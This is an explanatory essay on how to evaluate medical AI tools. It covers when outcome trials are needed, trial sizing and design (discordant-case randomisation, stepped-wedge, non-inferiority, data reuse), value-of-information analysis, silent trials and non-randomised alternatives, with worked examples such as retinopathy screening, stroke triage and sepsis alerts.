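Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, use retinopathy as an example of a well-grounded target for AI. The disease produces visible changes in the retina, so a photograph shows the damage itself. In a 2016 study, software had high sensitivity and specificity on stored images, measured against ophthalmologists' judgements. Mukundan and colleagues conclude that this supports using software to detect the disease, but that each programme still has to check the software with its own patients and image quality.

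If the software refers the same patients to the same specialists, an outcome trial has almost nothing left to test. The programme needs to show that the software is about as accurate as its graders. Suppose it will accept a sensitivity up to 5 percentage points lower, and that the software and graders disagree about 10% of the patients who need referral. If the two are equally sensitive, a study in which both read the same photographs needs about 310 such patients to have an 80% chance of showing that the software is within that margin. If one in ten people screened needs referral, the study must photograph about 3,100 people. Someone still has to choose the margin, and Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues found that MSAC's guide does not explain how to show that a new test is no less accurate than the old one.

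The argument weakens if the software refers more people than the graders did. The extra patients would probably have milder disease. A specialist would examine them before any treatment, but they could fill the clinic and delay care for others.

A mammography reader that finds more cancers meets at least three of the conditions for a trial. Most of the extra cancers in MASAI were in situ or slow-growing, counting cancers can't reveal overdiagnosis, and the plausible effects range from saving lives to causing needless surgery. But a trial of the effect on deaths could need more than 4 million women. If nobody can run that trial, screening programmes will have to decide without proof that the extra detection is beneficial. A programme that mainly wants to save radiologists' time could instead set the software to find about as many cancers as two radiologists do. If the software also finds the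 same kinds of cancer, the programme needs much the same evidence as for the retinopathy reader.

### A tool that prioritises stroke scans

In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can remove the clot through a catheter, and trials have shown that this reduces disability in suitable patients and works better the sooner it is done. Scan-prioritising software checks brain scans as they arrive, moves those with suspected blockages to the top of the radiologist's list and may also alert the stroke team.

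The treatment is already proven. Radiologists read every scan anyway, so the software should find few extra cases, and the main uncertainty is whether it gets patients treated sooner. An alert that arrives within seconds saves no time if the patient then waits for an operating team. A randomised trial comparing the time from arrival to treatment can settle this, as one did for the Taiwanese heart attack alert. Long follow-up for disability would add less, because earlier trials link faster treatment to better recovery.

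The trial should also record delays to patients whose scans are not flagged, because an average over flagged patients would not show them. Suppose each scan takes 5 minutes to read and a flagged scan moves ahead of six others. The flagged patient's result arrives 30 minutes sooner, and the other six patients each wait 5 minutes longer. This is worthwhile if the flag is correct. But if it is a false alarm and one of the six has a stroke that the software missed, the patient who most needs treatment waits longer.

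The conclusion would change if the software also found blockages in small arteries that radiologists tend to miss. The benefit of removing those clots is less certain, so they would count as extra cases under the 2006 rule.

### A newer model in a tested system

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult tested a version running on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better, and describe their results as a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what the technology can do. A model's name may not identify which version investigators tested. In *Authors' Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) agree with a critic that a label such as "GPT-4" can cover versions that behave differently.

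*Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows how much we can learn about a new version of a tool from a trial of an earlier one. The method suits tools with a few possible outputs, such as "alert" and "no alert". In the invented example below, a trial has compared an old sepsis alert with no alert, and the hospital wants to know how a more accurate version would affect 10,000 similar patients.

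| Who would be flagged | Patients | Deaths with no alert | Deaths with old version | Deaths with new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions flag | 800 | 200 | 164 | At most 164 |
| Only the old version flags | 100 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Only the new version flags | 200 | 20 | 20 | Unknown |
| Neither flags | 8,900 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 360 | At most 344, plus the unknown deaths |

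The old trial shows what happens after an alert to patients whom both versions flag, and its control group shows what happens without an alert to patients whom only the old version flags. But the trial had no alerts for the 200 patients whom only the new version flags. Its data alone can't rule out that all 200 would die after an alert, for a total of 544 deaths, though this is very unlikely. The other groups have 344 deaths, so the new version is sure to beat the old one only if fewer than 16 of these 200 patients die. Since 20 would die without an alert, the new alerts would have to prevent at least 5 deaths.

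An old trial is therefore much more useful for judging a version that raises fewer alerts than for judging one that raises more. As in the 2006 rule, evidence is missing for the extra cases.

*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) narrows the range by assuming that a correct output never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. Suppose reviewers later establish that 50 of the 200 patients had sepsis, and that 15 of those 50 died without an alert. Under the assumption, at most 15 of the 50 would die with an alert. Alerts for the other 150 patients would be false, and the assumption sets no limit on the harm from false alerts, so in the worst case all 150 would die. The worst case for the 200 patients therefore falls from 200 deaths to 165.

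The "at most 164" in the table also depends on Chen and Oberst's assumption that if two versions give the same output, the more accurate one never leads to a worse outcome, because staff trust it at least as much. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, who include Oberst, now consider this unlikely to hold in most settings. Staff who trust a tool more will also follow its mistakes more often. Investigators can test such assumptions if their trial included versions that differ in accuracy, but passing the tests does not prove the assumptions true.

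Another proposal, described in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025), is to collect new data mainly where the old trial has none. The design, called BRIDGE, separates patients on whom the old and updated versions of a model agree from those whom only the updated version rates as high-risk. Old results can be reused for the first group, but treatment may work differently in the second. BRIDGE is designed for trials in which treatment follows the model's recommendation, whereas AI Consult's users often do not follow its advice.

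Comparing versions of AI Consult is harder because two language models rarely word their advice the same way. Penda could run a new model on the notes from the trial, check whether it raises red alerts for the same visits, and ask physicians to rate the advice without knowing which model produced it. If the new model did at least as well, the trial's reassuring safety results would probably still apply, although the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

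The old model has no proven benefit for an upgrade to preserve. A better model might not produce one either, since most of the old model's red alerts were already sound and clinical officers rarely followed them fully. The clinics could reasonably upgrade after the check on stored notes. A new trial would be more important if the upgrade changed what the system does, for example by letting it block a prescription.

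A rival product differs more from the product tested in the original trial than an upgrade does. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, October 2025), a report on a meeting about medical AI convened by the journal *JAMA*, describes the intervention as the software together with its screen design and the training that users receive. Two sepsis alerts could therefore flag the same patients and still have different effects, because one interrupts the doctor and the other sends a message to a nurse. A company can sell a generic drug without repeating the original trials because the drug contains the same active ingredient and reaches the same levels in the blood. Health AI has no accepted test of equivalence like this. A buyer can come closest by checking that both products flag the same patients at the same point in care, and that staff respond in the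 same way.

### When a trial is worth its cost

Some questions that only a trial can settle may not be worth settling. Value of information analysis estimates how much better decisions would be, on average, with more evidence. *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) explains that the option that looks best on current evidence may not be the best, so uncertainty leads to an expected loss. The expected value of perfect information is the loss that would be avoided, on average, by removing all uncertainty.

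The hypothetical screening tool from the linked-evidence calculation prevented bad outcomes if the extra cases benefited fully from treatment, and caused them if those cases benefited a quarter as much. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and a national programme will screen 10 million people over five years.

| Bad outcomes averted | Full benefit | Quarter of the benefit | Average |
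|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the tool now | 612 | −288 | 162 |
| Learn the truth, then decide | 612 | 0 | 306 |

On current evidence, the programme should adopt the tool because its average effect is positive. Perfect information would avert another 144 bad outcomes, because the programme could reject the tool if it was harmful. If the tool were beneficial in both columns, the programme would adopt it whatever the trial result, so the information would have no value.

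Real studies leave some uncertainty. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, calculate the expected gain from a study of a given size. In the screening example, a study with an 80% chance of identifying the right column would avert 54 bad outcomes on average. A study with a 60% chance would avert none, because adoption would still be better on average even after an unfavourable result. A small trial can therefore waste money even when the question is important.

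Suppose the better study costs £10 million and each bad outcome averted gives someone ten more years of healthy life. The study would cost about £18,500 per healthy year, which NICE would normally consider good value. Speed matters, because if the results arrive after three of the five years, only 4 million people can benefit and the cost rises to about £46,000 per healthy year. These figures exclude the price of the tool. A single hospital shouldn't have to pay for such a study, since one that screens 10,000 people would avert only about a twentieth of a bad outcome on average.

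Published methods for risk models answer a narrower question. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) compares following the model with treating everyone and treating no one, and defines

$$\text{EVPI} = E\left[\max(0, NB_{\text{model}}, NB_{\text{all}})\right] - \max\left(0, E[NB_{\text{model}}], E[NB_{\text{all}}]\right)$$

NB is net benefit, which is zero if no one receives treatment, and E is the average over what is still uncertain. Net benefit takes the value of treatment as given, so this EVPI measures the value of learning more about the model's predictions. It would be zero if the model's accuracy were known exactly, even if nobody knew whether the treatment worked. To decide whether to run an outcome trial, evaluators also have to include uncertainty about treatment and human response.

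Value of information can also justify using a tool without a statistically significant result. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI Consult led to 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The language model cost $0.04 per patient, or about $8 for each failure avoided if the estimate is right. For clinics that already have the system, another trial would probably not change the decision to keep it. The investigators and others involved decided not to extend the trial enough to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths. A health ministry that had to pay for computers, records software and training might value the result of another trial much more.

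### Should every tool have an outcome trial?

Rodger and colleagues argue that tests should meet the same standard as drugs, partly because an accuracy study can never show that a new test is better than the reference standard. They imagine a scanner that detects only the clots that will become dangerous. An accuracy study would count every harmless clot the scanner ignored as a miss, and the developers might abandon it. A trial that measured patients' health could show that the scanner was better than the reference standard. The same could happen to a mammogram reader that ignored harmless tumours. A trial also counts patients whose test fails or gives an unclear result, while accuracy studies often leave them out.

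Requiring trials by default also protects against misplaced confidence. Before CAST, many doctors thought the case for suppressing extra heartbeats was strong enough to prescribe the drugs. If developers can avoid a trial by arguing that their chain of evidence is strong, they will all have a reason to do so. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, compare today's medical AI with medical research in the 1990s, when researchers had become preoccupied with surrogate endpoints. They want developers to train and evaluate models on patients' outcomes after treatment, although they would accept observational records as well as trials. Some funders already require randomised trials. Adapa, Kotte and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, describe a $60 million programme for AI health tools in low- and middle-income countries that requires them alongside economic and implementation studies.

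One reason to run trials only where the chain is weak is that patients, money and investigators are scarce. Angus and colleagues call reliance on trials as the default "quite impractical", at least as researchers now conduct them. A tool's effect depends so much on its setting that each tool might need several trials, and measuring the outcomes could cost more than developing the tool. In one study of whether a smartwatch could identify atrial fibrillation, investigators had to enrol more than 400,000 people. If every tool needed a trial, many trials would be too small to be informative, like most of the diagnostic trials in the earlier surveys. A trial may also be unethical if every link in the chain is well supported, because the control group may be getting a test that investigators know to be inferior. Rodger and colleagues accept that investigators must not assign patients to such a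 test.

This approach depends on assessors correctly judging which chains are weak. They often have little evidence about changed decisions or about harm to patients who test negative, and they may mistake a gap in the evidence for the absence of a problem.

Supporters of monitored deployment argue that trials are too slow for software. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, point out that a trial often takes several years from design to publication, so the model may be out of date by the end. Medical practice also changes. International guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. A trial running at the time would have faced changes in both usual care and the outcome. Results from one hospital also may not apply to another. Fosset and colleagues cite a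 study of models for antipsychotic treatment in schizophrenia that performed well where researchers had trained them but barely better than chance elsewhere.

Physicians are adopting AI without waiting for trials. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* cites American Medical Association figures in which the share of physicians using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026, though this includes tools for paperwork and scheduling. Monitoring can at least produce evidence about how the current version works at a given hospital.

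Fosset and colleagues accept that tracking deaths after deployment can't show whether a tool caused any change, because there is no comparison group. They propose that worrying signals should trigger a formal trial. That could catch a tool that has stopped helping, but a tool that never helped might not produce a signal, because patients would do about as well as before. Monitoring therefore can't replace a first trial when the chain of evidence is weak. Many hospitals may also be unable to monitor AI tools well. Angus and colleagues quote Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, as saying he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. They add that most proposed monitoring checks safety or compliance, not whether patients do better.

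Much of this dispute is about the cost and speed of trials. Angus and colleagues note that insurers and other businesses routinely run quick randomised comparisons of their digital tools, while health systems rarely do. If a hospital could switch a tool on for randomly chosen wards and count outcomes from its existing records, trials by default would be much easier to defend. At present costs, it seems better to reserve outcome trials for tools that meet one of the five conditions and where the findings would be worth the expense. Developers who want an exemption should have to show that each link holds, since they have the most to gain from assuming it.

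### What randomisation can't settle

A randomised trial can show whether a tool changed the outcome investigators chose to measure, but not whether they chose the right outcome. Agweyu and colleagues say it is still an open question which primary outcome suits a general-purpose tool in primary care. Measures for any one disease capture too little of what the tool does, and deaths and hospital admissions are too rare.

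Investigators often combine several events into one outcome. Suppose that, among 10,000 patients, a tool reduces return visits from 190 to 140 but increases deaths from 10 to 15. The combined outcome falls from 200 events to 155, a reduction of more than a fifth. Anyone who considers a death worse than ten return visits would say that the tool did more harm than good. A larger trial would measure the 45-event difference more precisely, but it wouldn't show how many visits are equivalent to a death. Mukundan and colleagues argue that the choice and weighting of the parts of any composite index define what it means, and that statistical fit can't settle that choice.

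Even survival may not be the right endpoint for everyone. An alert that leads to more intensive care could extend the life of a patient who would have preferred a shorter time at home. This is a reason to ask patients which outcomes matter before choosing the endpoint, but Angus and colleagues report that evaluators don't routinely include patients' perspectives. Going back to accuracy would not avoid these value judgements, because a threshold for treatment also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Investigators can also report each part of a combined outcome separately so that readers can apply their own weights, but a trial large enough for the combined outcome will usually be too small to give a clear answer on deaths.

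## Trial designs that test the link

The number of patients a trial needs depends on how common the outcome is and how much the tool could change it. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who have a bad outcome without and with the tool. The z terms depend on how much risk of a wrong answer the investigators will accept. For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real), they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. If a tool reduces bad outcomes from 2.0% to 1.6%, the trial needs

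$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0196 + 0.0157)}{0.004^2} \approx 17{,}300$$

patients in each group. The next table applies the formula to three outcomes, each of which the tool reduces by a fifth.

| Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 1,400 |
| 2.0% | 1.6% | 17,300 |
| 0.35% | 0.28% | 100,000 |

The rates in the second and third rows are close to the rates of treatment failure and of death or hospital admission, respectively, in the AI Consult trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients in total.

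The formula assumes that investigators randomise individual patients. If they randomise clinicians instead, each additional patient adds less information, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The usual correction multiplies the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. In the AI Consult trial, m was about 94. With that m and a ρ of 0.01, the number of patients needed per group would rise from 17,300 to about 33,400, treated by about 355 clinicians. Following each clinician for longer would reduce the number of clinicians needed, but not below 173 per group, because with this ρ one clinician's patients can't provide more information than 100 independent patients would.

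Investigators often have to guess outcome rates when they set a trial's size, and may guess badly. In *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs*, Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2021) describe a trial of two ways to examine patients with swallowing problems. Pneumonia developed in 14 of 76 patients in one group and 6 of 50 in the other, and the difference was not significant. Hot and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of that size would have required 986 patients. One remedy is to recalculate the trial's size partway through from the overall rate of outcomes, which doesn't reveal which group is doing better. This works only if outcomes arrive much faster than new patients enroll.

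### Randomising only discordant cases

A tool's output can change a patient's outcome only if it leads to a different decision. Suppose the tool and usual care would lead to different decisions for 10% of patients, and that the tool reduces bad outcomes among these discordant cases from 10% to 6%. A conventional trial would have to detect the resulting fall among all patients, from roughly 2.0% to 1.6%.

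| | Patients per group | Bad outcomes with usual care | Bad outcomes with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision either way | 15,600 | 173 | 173 |
| Different decision | 1,730 | 173 | 104 |
| All patients | 17,330 | 346 | 277 |

The whole difference of 69 comes from the discordant cases in the second row. In a real trial, chance would also make the two numbers in the first row differ slightly. Chance typically produces a difference between the groups of about 16 bad outcomes among the discordant cases alone and about 25 among all patients. Including the concordant patients therefore makes the effect harder to see.

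Investigators can avoid this by assessing every patient both ways and randomising only those for whom the two decisions differ, half to the decision based on the tool and half to the usual decision. To detect a fall from 10% to 6%, they need about 720 patients per group. They would have to assess about 14,400 people, compared with 34,700 in the conventional trial, and follow only 1,440. In *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011) found that giving everyone both tests reduced the number of recruits almost fourfold in one published example.

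Hot and colleagues show that the effect among discordant cases equals the overall effect divided by the share of patients who are discordant. In the Taiwanese trial of electrocardiogram alerts, deaths fell by 0.7 percentage points overall. If the alert helped only the 10% of patients it flagged, deaths among them fell by about 7 points, which matches Topol's figure.

To plan such a trial, investigators can divide the overall effect Δ into four kinds of change:

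$$\begin{aligned}\Delta = {}& P(\text{FN}\to\text{TP})\,\Delta(\text{FN}\to\text{TP}) + P(\text{TP}\to\text{FN})\,\Delta(\text{TP}\to\text{FN})\\ &+ P(\text{FP}\to\text{TN})\,\Delta(\text{FP}\to\text{TN}) + P(\text{TN}\to\text{FP})\,\Delta(\text{TN}\to\text{FP})\end{aligned}$$

For example, P(FN → TP) is the share of patients whose disease usual care misses and the tool finds, and Δ(FN → TP) is how much such a patient gains. An accuracy study that gives both tests to the same patients can measure the four shares. The gains are much harder to determine. Hot and colleagues suggest asking clinicians to estimate them.

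Sensitivity and specificity alone don't determine how often two tests disagree. Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, give an example based on a trial of two ways to check whether a woman's fallopian tubes are open. They assumed the least disagreement that the tests' accuracy allowed, 8.4%, and calculated that 780 discordant cases from 9,286 women would be enough. In their simulations of similar trials, assuming an intermediate level of disagreement roughly tripled the number of discordant cases needed. In many of the extra disagreements, the two tests would be equally likely to be right, which would lower the average benefit across discordant cases.

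Giving every patient both tests is unethical if one of them carries a serious risk, such as bleeding or a high dose of radiation. It is also impractical if one test interferes with the other or takes much longer. Software that reads an existing scan rarely has these problems. But the design also requires a usual-care decision made separately from the tool's, so that the two can be compared. AI Consult gives advice while the clinician is still writing the record, so nobody knows what the clinician would have decided without it.

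Randomisation can be unethical too. If software points out a probable tumour and a second radiologist agrees, investigators can't assign the patient to have it ignored. Even when there is real doubt, Rodger and colleagues object that staff would know the results conflicted, which could make patients harder to recruit and change how doctors treat them. In ordinary practice, a doctor who learned of a disagreement would probably order another test rather than follow either result.

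Random disclosure avoids some of these problems. Investigators run the tool on everyone but show its output for only a random half of the patients. They can analyse the whole trial conventionally and also look separately at the discordant cases. The treating doctors don't know which patients in the hidden group are discordant. Hot and colleagues describe an early example in which doctors saw blood-flow ultrasound results for only some of 150 women whose babies seemed to be growing too slowly. Hiding results still requires real doubt about their value. Investigators could agree to reveal findings that would be indefensible to hide, such as a large untreated bleed, but the trial would then not measure the benefit of detecting them.

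### Randomising treatment among newly flagged patients

If the main doubt is whether the extra cases benefit from treatment, investigators can randomise treatment among patients whom only the tool flags. The hypothetical screening tool in the linked-evidence calculation found 20 extra cases per 10,000 people, and in the pessimistic version, treatment lowered their risk of a bad outcome from 5% to 2.5%. A trial could detect that reduction with about 900 patients per group, but the programme would have to screen about 900,000 people to find those 1,800 patients.

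Unlike a trial of the whole tool, this design can show only whether acting on the extra flags helps, not whether staff would act on them in practice or what happens to patients whom the tool wrongly clears. It also requires patients with a confirmed disease to accept that they might not be treated immediately. That may be acceptable for a slow-growing tumour that doctors can monitor, but not for one that is clearly dangerous.

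### Randomising clinicians, hospitals or weeks

A clinician who has learnt from a tool's advice may apply it to the next patient, even if the tool is switched off. Randomising individual patients would then make care in the two groups more alike and hide some of the benefit. Agweyu and colleagues therefore randomised clinical officers and kept each officer in the same group throughout. The officers worked alone in their consulting rooms, so the investigators thought advice was unlikely to spread between them.

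*Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* describes a British trial that randomised 19 general practices because every clinician in a practice could use the software once it was installed. Trials can also randomise periods of time. In the German trial reported in *Taking a closer look*, two urgent-care practices used a diagnostic app only in randomly chosen weeks. Because each practice is compared with itself, this design usually needs fewer patients. However, *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for studies of AI in heart imaging, warns that what clinicians learn in one period may carry over into the next.

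In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the tool and switches to it at a randomly chosen time. The design suits a health service that plans to introduce the tool everywhere but can't do so at once. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes plans for such a trial in Brazil, with whole cities switching from ordinary to AI-assisted reading of chest X-rays. One drawback is that most results without the tool come from early in the trial and most results with it come from later. For example, if four hospitals introduced an alert that had no effect while death rates fell everywhere for other reasons, a simple comparison of results with and without the alert would make it appear to reduce deaths.

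| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals without the alert | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hospitals with the alert | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Death rate at every hospital | 10% | 9.5% | 9% | 8.5% | 8% |

With equal numbers of patients at each hospital, the average death rate is 9.5% without the alert and 8.5% with it. The difference disappears when investigators compare hospitals within the same quarter, so the analysis has to adjust for time.

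The review *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* reports that 16 American hospitals introduced ePNa, a tool that guides pneumonia treatment, in stages. Among 6,848 emergency patients, the odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower after its introduction (odds ratio 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.79). Guideline-concordant prescribing rose from 83.5% to 90.2%, and patients received antibiotics eight minutes sooner. These changes seem too small to explain such a large fall in deaths. The tool's guidance on other decisions, such as whom to admit, may have contributed, as may a general improvement in care. The review describes the trial as cluster-controlled rather than cluster-randomised. If the order was not random, hospitals that were already improving might have adopted the tool first.

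### Showing that a tool is no worse

Hospitals that want a tool to save time or money can rely on a non-inferiority trial like MASAI. The sample-size formula is almost the same, except that the margin (the largest worsening the investigators would accept) replaces the expected difference. If 2% of patients have a bad outcome in both groups, a margin of 0.4 percentage points requires about 19,200 patients per group, and a margin of 1 point requires about 3,100. The smaller trial is much cheaper, but a tool could pass it despite raising bad outcomes from 2% to almost 3%.

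Investigators should therefore justify the margin by what patients or the health service gain, not by what makes the trial affordable. MASAI's margin of 20% meant accepting up to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women in exchange for fewer readings. If the margin applies to a proxy, investigators must also explain what the largest worsening it allows would mean for patients' health.

Poor adherence is a particular danger in these trials. If staff ignore a tool, both groups receive the same care, and the tool will tend to appear non-inferior however bad its advice is. Repeated software updates are another danger. If each of three successive updates were allowed 20% more bad outcomes than the version before it, the third could have 73% more than the original. Comparing each update with the original standard of care would prevent this.

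### Reusing data from an earlier trial

BRIDGE reuses old results for patients whom both versions of a model flag as high-risk, so investigators recruit new patients mainly from those whom only the updated version flags. If the old and new trials would be the same size and flag equal shares of people, the number of new patients is

$$N_{\text{new}} = N \times (1 - c)$$

where N is the size of a conventional trial and c is the share of patients flagged by the new model whom the old model also flagged.

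*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* applies this to Mirai, a model that predicts breast cancer from mammograms. In the simulated trial, women with the highest Mirai scores would have either MRI or ordinary mammography, and the outcome would be advanced cancer within three years. The researchers assumed that MRI would reduce the rate of advanced cancer from 2% to 1.4%. Detecting that difference would take 20,392 women. On real mammograms, an earlier model had also flagged 46.6% of the women in Mirai's top 5%. Reusing data on 9,503 women would therefore reduce recruitment to 10,889 and save about $2.85 million in MRI scans.

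These savings are hypothetical because no such earlier trial took place. They also depend on someone having already run a full trial of the old model. Recruitment across both trials would fall by about 23%. With an older model that estimated breast density instead of cancer risk, the overlap was only 2.5%, so almost nothing could be reused. The overlap ranged from 14% to 50% for electrocardiogram models and from 52% to 65% for sepsis models.

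BRIDGE also assumes that patients flagged by both models would have had the same outcomes in the new trial as in the old one. The two trials must therefore recruit similar patients, define outcomes the same way and offer the same treatment after a flag. Clinicians must follow both models equally closely, and equipment must measure the models' inputs the same way in both trials.

Changes in medical practice can break these assumptions. The researchers give the example of more high-risk women taking tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer. If this lowered the rate of advanced cancer from 2% to 1.5% and MRI still prevented 30% of cases, the true benefit would fall from 0.6 to 0.45 percentage points, but the estimate from the old data would still be 0.6. Reusing data is most useful for trials with long follow-up, but those data are also the most likely to be out of date.

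### Making a null result informative

A conventional trial that finds no benefit doesn't by itself show why. The tool may have been inaccurate, staff may have ignored it, or the treatment may not have worked. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues recommend working out in advance the steps by which a test could affect patients, and measuring each one. The table adapts that advice to AI tools.

| Step | What to record | What a problem here would suggest |
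|---|---|---|
| Output | Software version, inputs and output for every patient, with the output hidden in the control group | The tool was inaccurate in these patients |
| Delivery | Whether and when a clinician saw the output | The output was late or easy to miss |
| Decision | The clinician's plan before and after seeing it | Staff distrusted the tool, or it told them nothing new |
| Treatment | What the patient received, and when | Care was delayed somewhere else |
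| Health | Outcomes in everyone randomised, including patients the tool cleared | The treatment didn't help, or the trial was too small |

Asking clinicians to write down a plan before they see the output may change how they use the tool, so investigators might do this for only a random sample of patients. In the control group, investigators can record the same decisions without showing clinicians any output.

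Recording the software version matters because a supplier may update the model during the trial. The comparison would still be randomised, but the result would be an average over several versions. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* notes that reporting guidelines for AI trials call for investigators to specify how they will handle updates and errors. Keeping the inputs would also let researchers run later models on the same patients, which BRIDGE requires.

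*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises against giving only one group extra training or a better screen design along with an AI tool, because the effects of these changes can be confused with the effect of the software. If a hospital can't introduce the tool without training, the trial can still show whether the combination works, but not how much the AI contributed.

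Investigators should measure harms separately, because many affect patients who were not flagged. They should count missed diagnoses among patients the tool cleared, complications of unnecessary tests, and delays for other patients. Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If none of 5,000 patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 10,000.

Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues (2017), in *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias*, judged 101 of 103 trials of tests to be at risk of bias. Only 4% blinded clinicians, which is rarely possible when clinicians have to act on the result. Only 21% blinded the people who assessed outcomes, which is usually easier and was done in the AI Consult trial. When dropout differed between groups by at least 5 percentage points, it was usually higher in the group with the new test. Patients who drop out may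 have done worse than those who stay, so this can make a new test look better than it is.

### Silent trials as a first stage

A silent trial can show how often the tool would disagree with clinicians and how often the patients they disagree about have bad outcomes. This helps investigators decide whether to run a randomised trial and how large to make it. Suppose investigators expect disagreement about 10% of patients, as in the earlier example, but a silent trial finds only 5%. If the tool helps each discordant patient as much as expected, bad outcomes would fall from 2.0% to 1.8% instead of 1.6%. A conventional trial would then need about 73,000 patients per group, and investigators might choose random disclosure instead or abandon the plan.

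The silent stage should also uncover technical failures that would waste a trial, such as missing data, slow results, or types of patients the model can't handle. Joshi and colleagues also suggest measuring how well the model predicts an early outcome that correlates with the outcome that matters.

Most published silent trials are less useful than this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the model's output against what on-site clinicians established about the patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that silent trials have no formal guidelines and that an international project, CANAIRI, is developing some.

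### When a non-randomised comparison can stand in

When every hospital in a region has already adopted a tool, or the outcome is too rare for an affordable trial, a non-randomised comparison is most credible if it compares patients by whether their clinicians had access to the tool rather than whether they used it. The TREWS study of sepsis alerts compared patients by use. Comparisons can also mislead when adoption is voluntary, because hospitals that choose a new tool may also be better staffed or improving faster.

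*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using the strongest available alternative to a randomized trial and stating its assumptions openly. One alternative, regression discontinuity, is possible for many AI alerts because they fire at a fixed score. If an alert fires at 60, a sudden drop in deaths at that score would suggest that the alert helps, because patients who score 59 and 61 have almost the same risk. This design assumes that nothing else about care changes at the threshold. It needs many patients near that score, and its result may not apply to patients with much higher scores.

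A difference-in-differences study compares the change in outcomes at hospitals that adopt a tool with the change over the same period at hospitals that don't. It allows for lasting differences between hospitals but assumes that their outcomes would have followed the same trend without the tool. Investigators can partly check this assumption by comparing trends over several years before adoption. An instrumental-variable study uses something that affects whether clinicians have the tool but has no other effect on patients, such as brief software failures at unpredictable times. A failure that also disables the laboratory system would not qualify.

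Researchers can also reduce avoidable mistakes through target trial emulation, in which they write the protocol of the trial they would have run and apply it to existing records. Van Kessel and colleagues note that this is faster and cheaper than a new trial. For an alert, researchers would start counting outcomes when a patient first crossed the alert threshold, before anyone knew how staff would respond. Target trial emulation can't correct for differences between patients that the records don't contain.

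The size of the apparent effect also matters, because bias could easily produce a small one. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* studied 166,468 admissions to three Korean hospitals that introduced an alert called DeepCARS at different times. Deaths were 15% lower after the hospitals introduced it, and 29% lower in an analysis that matched similar patients. The researchers calculated an E-value of 2.17 for the matched result, which means an unrecorded factor could explain the whole 29% reduction only if it was associated with both the alert period and death by a risk ratio of at least 2.17. The same calculation gives about 1.6 for the 15% reduction, so a weaker factor could explain it.

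VITAL-MD, a randomised stepped-wedge trial of DeepCARS, finished recruiting at four other Korean hospitals in March 2026. According to *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, the investigators expect to submit the first results in 2027. If the trial finds a similar reduction in deaths, hospitals will have more reason to trust the earlier study. If it doesn't, the cause may be bias in the earlier study or a real difference between the hospitals. The three hospitals in the earlier study had no rapid-response teams, while the four in the trial are large academic centres, where the alert may add less.
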